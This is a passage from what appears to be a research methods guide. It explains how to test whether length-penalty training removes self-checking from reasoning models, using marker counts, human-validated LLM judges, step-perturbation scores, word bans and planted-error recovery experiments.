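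A model can therefore become much more accurate without ever writing "wait". The counts can't rule out that some of the 17 models checked their work in other words. But an investigator who finds no "wait" in a model's reasoning should check whether the models it was trained from wrote it before concluding that training removed anything.

### The transplant experiment

Kou and colleagues also trained a model to write "wait" and then measured how reinforcement learning changed its use of the word. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model that almost never writes "wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning without a length penalty, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, the average response had shrunk from 2,466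 to 767 tokens, and "wait" did not appear once in about 3 million tokens.

The training did put pressure on the model to be brief, even though the reward formula has no term for length. It cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses hit that limit and received no reward. Like the token limit in ThinkPrune, this favors shorter traces.

The researchers tested this in two ways. They fine-tuned a model on only 64 traces. It hit the limit less often, in 18.5% of responses, and its use of the word also fell, from 1.60 times per 1,000 tokens to twice in 2.5 million tokens. They also repeated the main experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Among finished responses, use of the word fell from 7.45 times per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

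| Seeding and token limit | Responses cut off before reinforcement learning | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 traces, 3,072 tokens | 48.4% | 7.52, 0 | 41.0%, 77.6% |
| 512 traces, 8,192 tokens | 23.3% | 7.45, below 0.01 (finished responses) | 43.9%, 68.2% |

Kou and colleagues concluded, by a rule they had fixed in advance, that the training penalised the marker itself and not only long responses, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. Initially, 23.3% of responses still hit the longer limit, so the pressure for brevity was reduced but not eliminated. And when they seeded the model with "Next," instead of "Wait,", reinforcement learning under the shorter limit also removed 88% of the "Next," markers, though "Next," has nothing to do with checking.

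A few hundred examples may have given the model a shallow habit that reinforcement learning undid. Results from OLMo-3 fit this explanation. OLMo-3 had learned to write "wait" during much longer training, and two versions of the researchers' recipe left its rate of "wait" at 97% and 81% of the starting value.

The experiment is also better evidence about a word than about checking. The researchers could replace "Wait," with "Next,", or delete it, without changing the rest of each trace. So the word contributed little to the training examples, and the model could have stopped using it without checking any less. The gain in accuracy didn't depend on the word either, because the same recipe brought two unseeded copies of the base model to about 74% accuracy.

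A marker can vanish even when the reward contains no length penalty, so the comparison needs a control model trained without one. If the control loses as many checks as the shortened model, the penalty probably didn't cause the loss.

The control needs the same token limit and the same training software. Arora and Zanette saw responses shorten when training without a penalty (α = 0) because the software divided each response's contribution to training by its length. Once they removed that division, training at α = 0 no longer changed the length.

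### Checking the judge

Labelling thousands of passages by hand is impractical, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it. Kou and colleagues give good reason to be careful with this. They took 60 sentences that OLMo-3 wrote either before reinforcement learning or late in it, and asked ten annotators with PhD-level training to agree on which ones revised earlier work. The annotators did not know which version had written each sentence. Kou and colleagues then weighted the results by how common each type of sentence was.

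| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions before reinforcement learning | Revisions late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The first judge showed revisions halving, while the human labels showed them becoming much more common. Yet the judge's overall agreement with the panel looked respectable. It scored 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the second judge scored 0.71. The first judge's mistakes were concentrated in sentences the model wrote before reinforcement learning. It labelled 26.0% of those sentences as revisions when the true figure was about 1.3%, so nearly all of those labels were wrong.

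Sixty sentences are too few to estimate the size of the change precisely. The 95% interval around the panel's 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The annotators reached their labels through discussion, so there is no record of how often they disagreed at first. But the audit does show that a single agreement score can hide an error that reverses the result.

The same thing could easily happen with a shortened model, which writes in a different style from its starting model, so it makes sense to validate the judge.

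1. Write the labelling rules before looking at any results. They should say how to treat a second solution, a repeated line of arithmetic and a "wait" with nothing after it.
2. Run the judge on passages from the starting, shortened and control models. Hide which model wrote each passage and remove any opening marker, as Kou and colleagues did for their first judge, so that the label depends on what the passage does.
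3. From each model, draw a random sample of the passages that the judge labelled as checks and another of those that it did not.
4. Have at least two people label these passages independently, without seeing the judge's labels, and record their agreement before they settle any differences.
5. Estimate the judge's errors separately for each model and use them to correct its counts.

Agreement between two language models is no substitute for the fourth step, since both may make the same mistake.

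The correction in the last step is simple. Let *f* be the share of passages that the judge labels as checks, *a* the share of those that people confirm, and *b* the share of the remaining passages that people find to be checks after all. The corrected rate is

*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*.

Suppose the judge labels 10% of the starting model's passages as checks and 4% of the shortened model's, an apparent fall of more than half. People then read 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled passages from each model. For the starting model, they confirm 80 of the labelled checks and find 2 checks among the unlabelled passages, so the corrected rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 9.8%. For the shortened model, they confirm 90 and find 7 that the judge missed, perhaps because the model now recomputes a line without introducing it as a check. Its corrected rate is 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.07, or 10.3%, so the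 share of passages that are checks did not fall.

However, the second figure is imprecise. Finding 7 checks in 100 passages is compatible with a true share from about 3% to 14%, which puts the corrected rate between roughly 6% and 17%. Most passages fall in the group that the judge did not label as checks, so a small error there has a large effect on the corrected rate, and extra human labelling helps most in that group.

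### Comparing responses of equal length

Even when checks are labeled perfectly, shorter responses have less room for them. Arora and Zanette are reported to have found that the average number of backtracks per MATH-500 response fell from 19.14 to 6.39. An earlier version of their paper doesn't count backtracks, but the response lengths it gives show how much the interpretation of this drop depends on which model the figures describe.

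A two-thirds drop in backtracking per response could mean that the model backtracks less readily, or only that it writes less. With the strongest penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank from 4,044 to 1,719 tokens, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's shrank from 5,310 to 1,716. If the two-thirds figure belongs to the larger model, backtracking fell from 4.7 to 3.7 per 1,000 tokens, but if it belongs to the smaller one, the rate rose slightly, from 3.6 to 3.7.

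Researchers who applied the same reward to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, counted uses of "wait" as a sign of backtracking. On mathematics problems, the model used "wait" less often per token as training progressed. The longest correct response to a problem tended to have a higher rate than the shortest, so a reward for brevity would also have favoured responses with fewer backtracks. The researchers also grouped responses to multiple-choice questions by length and found that, among the shorter responses, the model trained with a strong penalty used "wait" at a higher rate than either the starting model or a control model.

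The fall and the rise come from different sets of questions, so they may not reflect the same change. But both can happen on a single set. Suppose 80% of the starting model's responses are 5,000 tokens long, with 4 checks per 1,000 tokens, and the other 20% are 1,000 tokens long, with 1 check per 1,000. In the shortened model, only 20% of responses are long, with 5 checks per 1,000 tokens, and 80% are short, with 2 per 1,000. The rate of checking has risen at both lengths, but the overall rate has fallen from 3.9 to 3.7 per 1,000 tokens because a much larger share of the text now comes from short responses, which have fewer checks per token.

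To separate the two effects, the investigator can calculate how many checks the starting model would write if its responses had the same lengths as the shortened model's. Here that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20, or 4.8 per response. The starting model averages 16.2 checks and the shortened model 6.6, so the shortened model writes fewer checks than the starting model but more than the 4.8 expected from its response lengths.

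Matching responses by length alone can compare easy problems with harder ones. A 1,000-token response from the starting model probably answers an easy question, while one from the shortened model may answer a question that used to take 3,000 tokens. A better method is to sample many responses to each problem from both models and compare those of similar length within each problem. If the two models' response lengths no longer overlap on a problem, this method can't give a fair comparison.

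### Finding checks in other words

If the shortened model appears to have lost its checks, the last step is to look for checks that the labels missed. The investigator can start by listing the words that open sentences in each model's traces and sorting them by how much their frequency changed. Someone then has to read a sample of sentences for each word that became more common, because the word may or may not introduce checks. In the transplant experiment of Kou and colleagues, "Next," became nearly five times as frequent while "wait" disappeared. The model in their survey that favours "but" and "perhaps" wrote them 98 and 28 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.2 for "wait".

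Many checks have no special opening, so the arithmetic is a better guide to them. The goat problem gives a total of 56 legs. If "That makes 32 + 24 = 56 legs" appears in the trace after g = 8, a number from the question has reappeared after the answer, which is typical of substitution. A recomputation leaves the same expression, such as 56 − 40 = 16, in two places. A model may also reverse an operation, multiplying 7 by 12 after dividing 84 by 7, or reach the same answer by a second route. A program can search for all these patterns.

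The program should only suggest passages for someone to read. Kou and colleagues built a detector for one simple pattern, the model restating a quantity with a different value. Another language model reviewed 50 passages the detector had flagged and confirmed only 5. The detector also missed all 19 value changes that the reviewing model found among passages their first judge had labelled as revisions.

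The investigator should search the final answer as well as the trace for written checks, because a model may move its working into the answer. In the 1 + 1 example, Arora and Zanette's trained model does the sum in its trace and then writes it out again for the user. It could be recomputing the sum or just presenting its solution. The text doesn't show which, so the investigator should label such cases separately and report the rate of written checks with and without them.

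## Find out whether the removed checks had affected answers

Some of the starting model's checks may not have affected its answers, and a count of lost checks includes those too. If none of the lost checks affected an answer, removing them did no harm, and the investigator has no missing error correction to explain. Three tests on the starting model can help settle whether the checks affected answers. They work best on the problems where the shortened model stopped writing checks, because a check that made no difference in school arithmetic may still have mattered in competition geometry.

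### Follow the answers through the trace

A reasoning model often states an answer and then keeps working. The first test is to list every candidate answer in a trace, in order, and mark each one right or wrong. Kang and colleagues did this for eight models of 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces from each model across five mathematics benchmarks. A language model picked out the candidate answers, and human reviewers accepted about 94% of a sample of 426.

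The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning the answer stayed the same, whether right or wrong. Corrective reflections, which replaced a wrong answer with a right one, usually made up less than 2%.

That is a small share of reflections, but it can account for a large share of the mistakes a model fixes. On MATH-500, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, stated an answer about seven times per trace, which makes about six reflections per problem, or nearly 3,000 across the benchmark. Its first answer was right on 92.2% of problems and its final answer on 97.4%, a net gain of 26 problems. If one reflection fixed each of those, fewer than 1% of the reflections removed two-thirds of the model's errors.

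| Benchmark (Qwen3-8B) | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |

For this model, later reflections repaired the largest share of errors on MATH-500, the easiest of these benchmarks. A length penalty puts the most pressure on checks in easy problems, so the first checks to disappear may include ones that had been correcting answers. But some of the gain on MATH-500 may be an artefact. If the extractor recorded an intermediate value as the first answer, the real answer that followed would look like a correction. About 6% of extractions were wrong, which could explain a good part of the five-point gain.

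A confirmatory reflection may also have been a working check, like the sum in the goat problem, which would have exposed a wrong answer. If the model's first answers are right 98% of the time, even a perfect check will confirm them 98% of the time. The useful figure is therefore how often the model corrects a wrong first answer. Kang and colleagues also count a reflection as confirmatory when it leaves a wrong answer in place. An investigator should report these missed errors separately from confirmations of correct answers.

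Another way to test this is to intervene and stop the model at its first answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise sentences that contain a candidate answer, and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model that predicts from the question alone whether reflection is likely to help. For questions where it was, they let Qwen3-8B continue to its third candidate answer. The accuracy loss shrank from 3.8 points to 2.9, and the reduction in tokens fell from 29.9% to 24.5%.

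These losses may overstate the value of reflection. The detector sees only the question and one sentence at a time, so it may stop the model at a value that is not its answer. On AIME 2024, stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although the first and final answers in the full traces differed in accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Confirmatory reflections can matter in training even if they change no answers. The researchers took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of each, cut at the first through sixth candidate answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on each version, keeping total training tokens equal. On average, models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted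 for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

Training on examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting themselves. As the share of training traces containing a correction rose from 0% to 100%, the rate at which the models turned a wrong answer into a right one at the next attempt stayed at about 4% to 6%. Similarly, reinforcement learning in two other models raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

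Training a model on traces with the checks cut out could therefore lower accuracy by making its first attempts worse. An investigator who looked only at the final score might wrongly blame a loss of error correction.

### Change a step and see whether the answer moves

When a check agrees with what the model had already written, tracking the answers cannot show whether the model used that check. Zhao and colleagues test whether a step was used by altering individual steps, and they summarise the result as a True Thinking Score.

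The researchers treat each sentence of the trace as a step. They cut the trace off right after a step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full trace. They do this four times, once for each combination of an original or altered step with original or altered text before it. To alter text, they add or subtract up to 3 from the numbers in it. If the step has no numbers, they delete it.

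Two differences come out of these four probabilities:

*necessity* = P(original context, original step) − P(original context, altered step)

*sufficiency* = P(altered context, original step) − P(altered context, altered step)

The score is the average of their sizes, ignoring the signs:

*True Thinking Score* = ½ × (|*necessity*| + |*sufficiency*|).

They ignore the signs because a step that misleads the model has also affected its answer. The check in the goat problem, "8 goats have 32 legs and 12 hens have 24, and 32 + 24 = 56", can serve as an example, with invented probabilities.

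| Earlier steps | The check | Probability of answering 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.98 |
| Original | Altered | 0.96 |
| Altered | Original | 0.55 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.15 |

Necessity is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.40, so the score is 0.21. Altering the check has little effect when the earlier algebra is correct, because the model can take the answer from the algebra. If the algebra is wrong, the check makes the model more likely to answer 8. If necessity and sufficiency were both 0.004, the score would be 0.004 and the check would count as decorative, because the researchers' threshold is 0.005.

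On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B fell at or below that threshold. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but not consistently. Most steps seem to have had little or no effect, and a few had a large one. When a distilled 7-billion-parameter model worked on AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

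Verification steps can be decorative too. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then works through it again under the word "Check". Altering this second pass changed the probability of the answer by less than one hundred-billionth. But the breakdown by type covers only low-scoring steps, most of which were calculations, so it does not give the figure an investigator would want, the proportion of checks that are decorative.

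The score can also understate a check's effect. Written checks often work by changing what the model writes next. If a sum comes to 59 legs where the question gives 56, the model may go back and find its mistake several sentences later. Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately, so it can't do this. A check could score close to zero in their test and still lead to a correction when the model can keep writing.

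A high score may show only that the sentence affected the answer, not that it worked as a check. The goat check contains the words "8 goats", so the model may recover the right answer by copying it, without comparing anything with 56. Whether a model uses a step can also change, since Zhao and colleagues could sometimes make a model use a decorative check by altering its hidden states.

### Delete the low-scoring steps

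If decorative steps do nothing, deleting them should not affect the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces by score, deleted some, and asked the model to answer from what was left. Deleting up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, preserved most of the model's accuracy on MATH. Starting with the highest-scoring steps reduced accuracy quickly.

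In this experiment, the model wrote the whole trace before anyone cut it. Suppose a check had led it to replace 4*g* + 2 × 20 with the correct equation. Removing the check would still leave the corrected equation for the model to use. Pruning shows how much text a model needs to give the answer, which may be less than it needed to find it.

The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces with half the steps removed. This is better evidence, because the fine-tuned model had to solve new problems itself. On MATH, its accuracy stayed at 88% while its average trace shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but about 66% is the share of tokens that remained. On GSM8K, the average trace shrank from 349 tokens to 279 and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

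The model clearly did not need all of its original text, but steady accuracy cannot show why.

### Ban the words that open checks

The third test stops the starting model from writing revision markers. At each token, the software lowers the markers' scores so far that the model almost never chooses them. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls its version NoWait and bans words including "wait", "hmm", "check", "verify" and "but".

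| Model | AMC 2023: accuracy, tokens saved | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens saved | AIME 2025: accuracy, tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% to 95.5%, 30% | 73.3% to 71.3%, 16% | 66.7% to 68.0%, 31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% to 96.0%, 29% | 70.0% to 69.3%, 26% | 59.3% to 62.7%, 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% to 96.7%, 13% | 81.3% to 83.3%, 16% | 66.7% to 64.4%, 14% |

Accuracy went up about as often as it went down, but these benchmarks are too small to rule out a modest loss. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a 2-point change over five runs is three attempts out of 150. The researchers also marked a response wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing. Shortening the traces could therefore raise accuracy because more would finish, which could hide some harm from lost checks.

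The ban hurt accuracy more on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking used 40% to 60% fewer tokens on four benchmarks, and its accuracy fell on all four, by 1.8 to 7.3 points.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried a narrower ban in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They noticed that reflections which only affirm earlier work tend to open with words the model gave a fairly low probability, so they blocked "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the model, average trace length fell by 8.4% to 18.7% in five models across AIME 2024, AMC 2023, GSM8K and MATH-500. Average accuracy rose or fell by no more than 0.7 points.

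Scores on some benchmarks changed more than the averages did. At a threshold of 0.9, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model gained 1 point on MATH-500 but lost 3.7 on AIME 2024. The researchers attribute losses at high thresholds to the removal of some necessary reflections.

They also blocked low-probability uses of "wait" in some of the responses sampled during Arora and Zanette's training for brevity. With α = 0.05, the average response length fell from about 4,300 tokens to 3,600, and accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.7%. The training for brevity had therefore probably left some unnecessary reflections in place.

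### The model can check in other words

Neither ban prevents checking. Under NoWait, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root in one AMC problem and substituted its solution into both original equations. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. Liu and colleagues sampled several continuations from the same point in a trace and found that one might open with "Wait" and another with "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake".

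Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They banned a longer list of words in two distilled models and used another language model to judge whether each response still contained reflection. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses that had contained reflection still contained it under the ban. In one response written under the ban, the model flags a possible mistake, rereads the problem and changes its answer from 170 to 350.

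They also tried asking the model, in the prompt, to avoid the words. This removed reflection from many GSM8K responses, but on another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, it sometimes made "wait" more common. Accuracy on GSM8K was 91.2% without any intervention, 89.5% with the ban and 87.7% with the prompt. The prompt removed more of the reflection and lowered accuracy more, as one would expect if some of the reflection was useful. But the prompt also required formal language throughout, which could itself have lowered accuracy.

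Unchanged accuracy under a ban is therefore weak evidence that checks were useless. The investigator has to label the checks that remain, as in the count of written checks, and look separately at the responses where the ban actually removed them. Even if accuracy holds in those responses, the starting model could have been checking without writing the checks down.

A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the banned words have uses besides self-checking. NoWait blocks "now" and "any", and Yu and colleagues block "I" and "we". To control for this, Yu and colleagues also tested bans on random words and on words of similar frequency. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher without the revision markers (66.0%) than without the random words (61.5%) or with no ban (63.7%).

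It is less clear that removing the checks helped the model reason. Yu and colleagues cut off responses at 4,096 tokens, and the model scored 21.6% on AIME 2024. When Liu and colleagues allowed the same model 32,000 tokens, it used about 13,800 on average and scored 50.8%. Many responses under the shorter limit must therefore have been cut off before the model reached an answer. A ban that shortened responses could raise the score under that limit even if it also removed useful checks.

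### Why the studies disagree about "wait"

Other results suggest that these words matter. Wang and colleagues applied NoWait to three Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models had learned to reason by imitating stronger models' traces, and their scores fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a competing way to shorten traces, argues that NoWait can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that "wait" often appears close to a jump in the probability of the answer. Kou and colleagues found the word more often after planted errors than after correct steps. They also cite work linking such turns in a trace to shifts in what probes read from hidden states.

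These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A word can be informative without having any effect of its own. If a model writes "wait" mostly when something has gone wrong, the word is useful to a monitor. But banning it might not make the model's answers worse, because the model would express the same doubt in other words.

The function of "wait" also depends on its position in the trace. *Oops, Wait* separates uses before the jump in probability, which usually extend or reconsider the reasoning, from uses after it, which usually double-check or restate a result. Kang and colleagues study only reflections that follow the first candidate answer, so these probably resemble the later group. They found that most of these reflections confirm an answer, but this doesn't show what "wait" does earlier in the trace, where some uses aren't checks and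 may instead redirect an unfinished solution.

The models differ as well. Wang and colleagues attribute the heavy losses in the smaller Qwen3 models to training by imitation, since the 32-billion-parameter model, trained with reinforcement learning, avoided such losses. But size could also be the reason. The distilled models that Liu and colleagues tested were also trained by imitation, yet they lost only about a point on average at the highest threshold. Their ban covered one word and still allowed its confident uses, so imitation may make a model fragile only when a ban removes much of its usual vocabulary.

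Problem difficulty can distort comparisons by making checking look harmful, as in the trigger-word counts from *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*. It can also make checking look useless, because easy problems leave few mistakes to catch. Kang and colleagues found that models stated more candidate answers per trace on easier benchmarks, so an average over all reflections gives extra weight to the problems with the fewest errors to repair.

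Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with one correct answer, where a check has something definite to test. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a more open task, which was to invent trick questions that met stated rules, explain why any of them failed and then try again. Of the 120 initial failures that the researchers could classify, 97 were followed by the same kind of failure. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the models retried only the failed questions and kept the rest. The models revised their questions in a separate round, not within a trace, but the result still suggests that a model can describe a fault correctly and then repeat it. An investigator should therefore not assume that results from mathematics carry over to more open tasks.

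A fairer test would hold the problem, the model and the position in the trace fixed, which is possible with the repeated sampling that Liu and colleagues used. When the starting model continues many times from the same point in a trace, it sometimes writes a check and sometimes moves on. Every token up to that point is the same, so chance decides which continuations begin with a check. The investigator can let each continuation run to its final answer, then compare the accuracy of those that began with a check and those that did not. It is best to do this separately for points where the current answer is right and points where it is wrong, because a check can repair only a wrong answer.

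The method is hard to apply at points where the model nearly always checks, because few continuations without a check are available for comparison. Liu and colleagues found that such points were more common for reflections that do more than affirm earlier work, and those may well be the checks that matter most.

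## Plant errors and see whether the model recovers

An investigator can know which checks disappeared and which of them had affected answers without knowing what the model with shortened reasoning does after a mistake. The most direct way to find out is to give both models the same mistake and let them continue. Because the experimenter supplies the mistake, it doesn't matter if one model makes fewer mistakes of its own.

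### Making the pairs

The investigator cuts off a correct trace partway and makes a second copy with an error in one step. In the goat problem, the clean copy might end with "2g + 40 = 56, so 2g = 16" and the altered copy with "2g + 40 = 56, so 2g = 18". Each model continues both copies many times. The investigator records whether each continuation contains a written check and whether its final answer is right. A model that follows the planted error will answer 9 instead of 8.

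The clean copies show how often a model flags an error that isn't there, and how often it reaches the right answer when no error has been planted. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) therefore reports recovery as a percentage of the model's accuracy on unaltered problems. If a model recovers from 57% of planted errors and solves 95% of clean copies, its scaled recovery is 60%.

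The model should continue the trace directly, without being asked a new question. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, point out that asking for the answer in a separate turn lets the model solve the problem again from the question. The trace also has to stay open, as it does in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), so the model can write a correction.

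The two models write in different styles, and either might do better when continuing text that resembles its own. The safest design is to truncate traces from both models and have each model continue both sets.

The position of the error may matter a lot. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed numbers in four-step solutions to GSM8K problems and had a 7-billion-parameter model continue from there. An error in the second step lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and one in the last step by about 52. They suggest that the model becomes more committed to its reasoning as it goes on, but an error in the last step also leaves little text in which to fix it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives a drop of about 60 points for numerical errors at every position. Errors should at least be planted at the same positions for both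 models.

### Sensitivity and willingness to raise an alarm

A model that writes "wait" after every step will catch every planted error, and its alarms will be worthless. Kou and colleagues separated sensitivity from mere readiness to write the word by borrowing two measures from signal detection theory. They recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences of the cut. The hit rate is the share of altered copies followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean copies followed by one. Then

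*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 when markers are equally common after errors and after correct steps, and rises as the difference between the two rates grows. The criterion, *c*, is higher when the model writes markers less often.

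Kou and colleagues applied this to OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. These are the results for "wait" alone:

| | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after a correct step | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After training | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Before training, the model's *z* is −0.073 for hits and −0.845 for false alarms. The difference is 0.77, and minus half the sum is 0.46. After training, the model wrote "wait" more readily, but its use of the word also distinguished errors from correct steps better.

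That training had no length penalty, so the figures do not show how brevity affects a model's alarms. But *d′* and the criterion are well suited to measuring this. Suppose a shortened version of the trained model wrote "wait" after only 30% of errors and 3.5% of correct steps. Its *d′* would still be 1.29, but its criterion would have risen to 1.17, meaning that it raised fewer alarms but could distinguish errors from correct steps as well as before. If the rates were instead 30% and 20%, *d′* would be 0.32, and a "wait" would be much weaker evidence of an error.

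These figures cover only written alarms. A model that never writes a marker has a *d′* of about zero, whatever happens in its hidden states. An alarm also doesn't guarantee recovery, since the model may write "wait" and then repeat the mistake. A two-sentence window misses later checks, so a test of recovery has to cover the whole continuation, including the final answer.

### Counting recoveries without a written check

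To look for unwritten checks, the investigator also needs the final answers. In an invented example, the starting model writes a check after 700 of 1,000 planted errors and recovers from 560 of those 700, or 80%. It recovers from 60 of the 300 errors with no written check, or 20%. Overall, it recovers from 620 of the 1,000, or 62%.

The shortened model writes a check after only 200 of the same errors. The explanations for the missing 500 checks predict different totals.

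| | Recoveries with a written check | Recoveries without one | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 560 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 62% |
| Shortened model, if checking stopped | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 32% |
| Shortened model, if checking moved inside | 160 of 200 | 460 of 800 | 62% |

If checking stopped and the recovery rates with and without a written check stayed the same, overall recovery would fall by almost half. If checking moved inside the model and worked as well as before, overall recovery would stay near 62%, and recovery without a written check would rise from 20% to 57.5%.

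Models can often recover from a planted error without writing out a check. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of four reasoning models. In three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% to 78% of the GSM8K traces ended with a wrong conclusion, but the model then gave the right final answer. Fewer than 6% of the traces contained an explicit correction. In one example, the trace concludes that the answer is $20 and the model then answers $18.

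A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected itself in the trace much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. In another 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively, it didn't correct the error in the trace but still gave the right answer.

The experiment did not include training these models for brevity, so their recovering without a written check does not show that a length penalty moved the checking inside. In some of these recoveries, the model may also have corrected the sum in writing as it set out its final answer.

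Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. When tested on partial solutions that ended in an error, the models never corrected it without first announcing the mistake.

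This is weak evidence against unwritten checks in general. The training examples always put the announcement before the correction, so a model that corrected itself silently would have had to break that pattern. The researchers also looked for a correction only in the steps right after the error, whereas most of Phan and colleagues' recoveries came after the trace had ended. But the result shows that some models correct errors only when they announce them, and such a model would stop correcting errors if it stopped writing its checks.

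### Why the recovery rates may not stay constant

The 32% prediction assumes that the 500 errors that lost their written checks are like the 300 that never had them, but they may differ. A model is more likely to write a check when an error is obvious, and an obvious error may also be easier to correct without a written check.

Suppose the starting model would have recovered from half of those 500 errors even without writing a check. If training only stopped the model from writing those checks, the shortened model would recover 160 times with a check, 60 times on the 300 errors that never had one and 250 times on the rest, or 47% overall. An investigator who expected 32% would wrongly attribute the other 15 percentage points to checking that training had moved inside the model, when the starting model could already recover without writing a check. The prediction can also be too high. If the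 shortened model keeps its written checks for the hardest errors, those checks will succeed less than 80% of the time, and overall recovery will be lower than predicted even though nothing else has changed.

The remedy is to pair the results by problem. Both models continue each altered trace many times, and the investigator picks out the errors that the starting model usually checks in writing and the shortened model usually doesn't. For those errors there are three rates to compare:

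- how often the starting model recovers when it writes a check
- how often the starting model recovers when it happens not to write one
- how often the shortened model recovers without writing one.

If these come to 80%, 50% and 50%, training removed the written checks and left the model's other means of recovery unchanged. A third figure near 80% would suggest that an internal process had replaced the written checks. A third figure of 20% would mean that training had weakened unwritten recovery too.

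The investigator should use separate runs to choose the errors and to measure recovery rates, for example by splitting the continuations in half. If an error is included because the starting model recovered from it in one run, that run is a success by definition. Counting it raises the starting model's recovery rate and makes the shortened model look worse in comparison.

### The model may have ignored the altered step

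A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without checking anything if it never uses the altered step. In the goat problem, "2g + 40 = 56" comes just before the false "2g = 18", so the model can work out g = 8 from the earlier equation, or from the question, without using the 18.

Jia and Mu show how often something like this may happen. They altered one step in correct solutions, had the model continue, and sorted the results into three groups. In "silent bypass" the model carries on with the correct reasoning as if the alteration were not there. In "self-correction" it points out the problem and recovers, and in "error propagation" it ends up with a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model:

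| Questions | Accuracy without alteration | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
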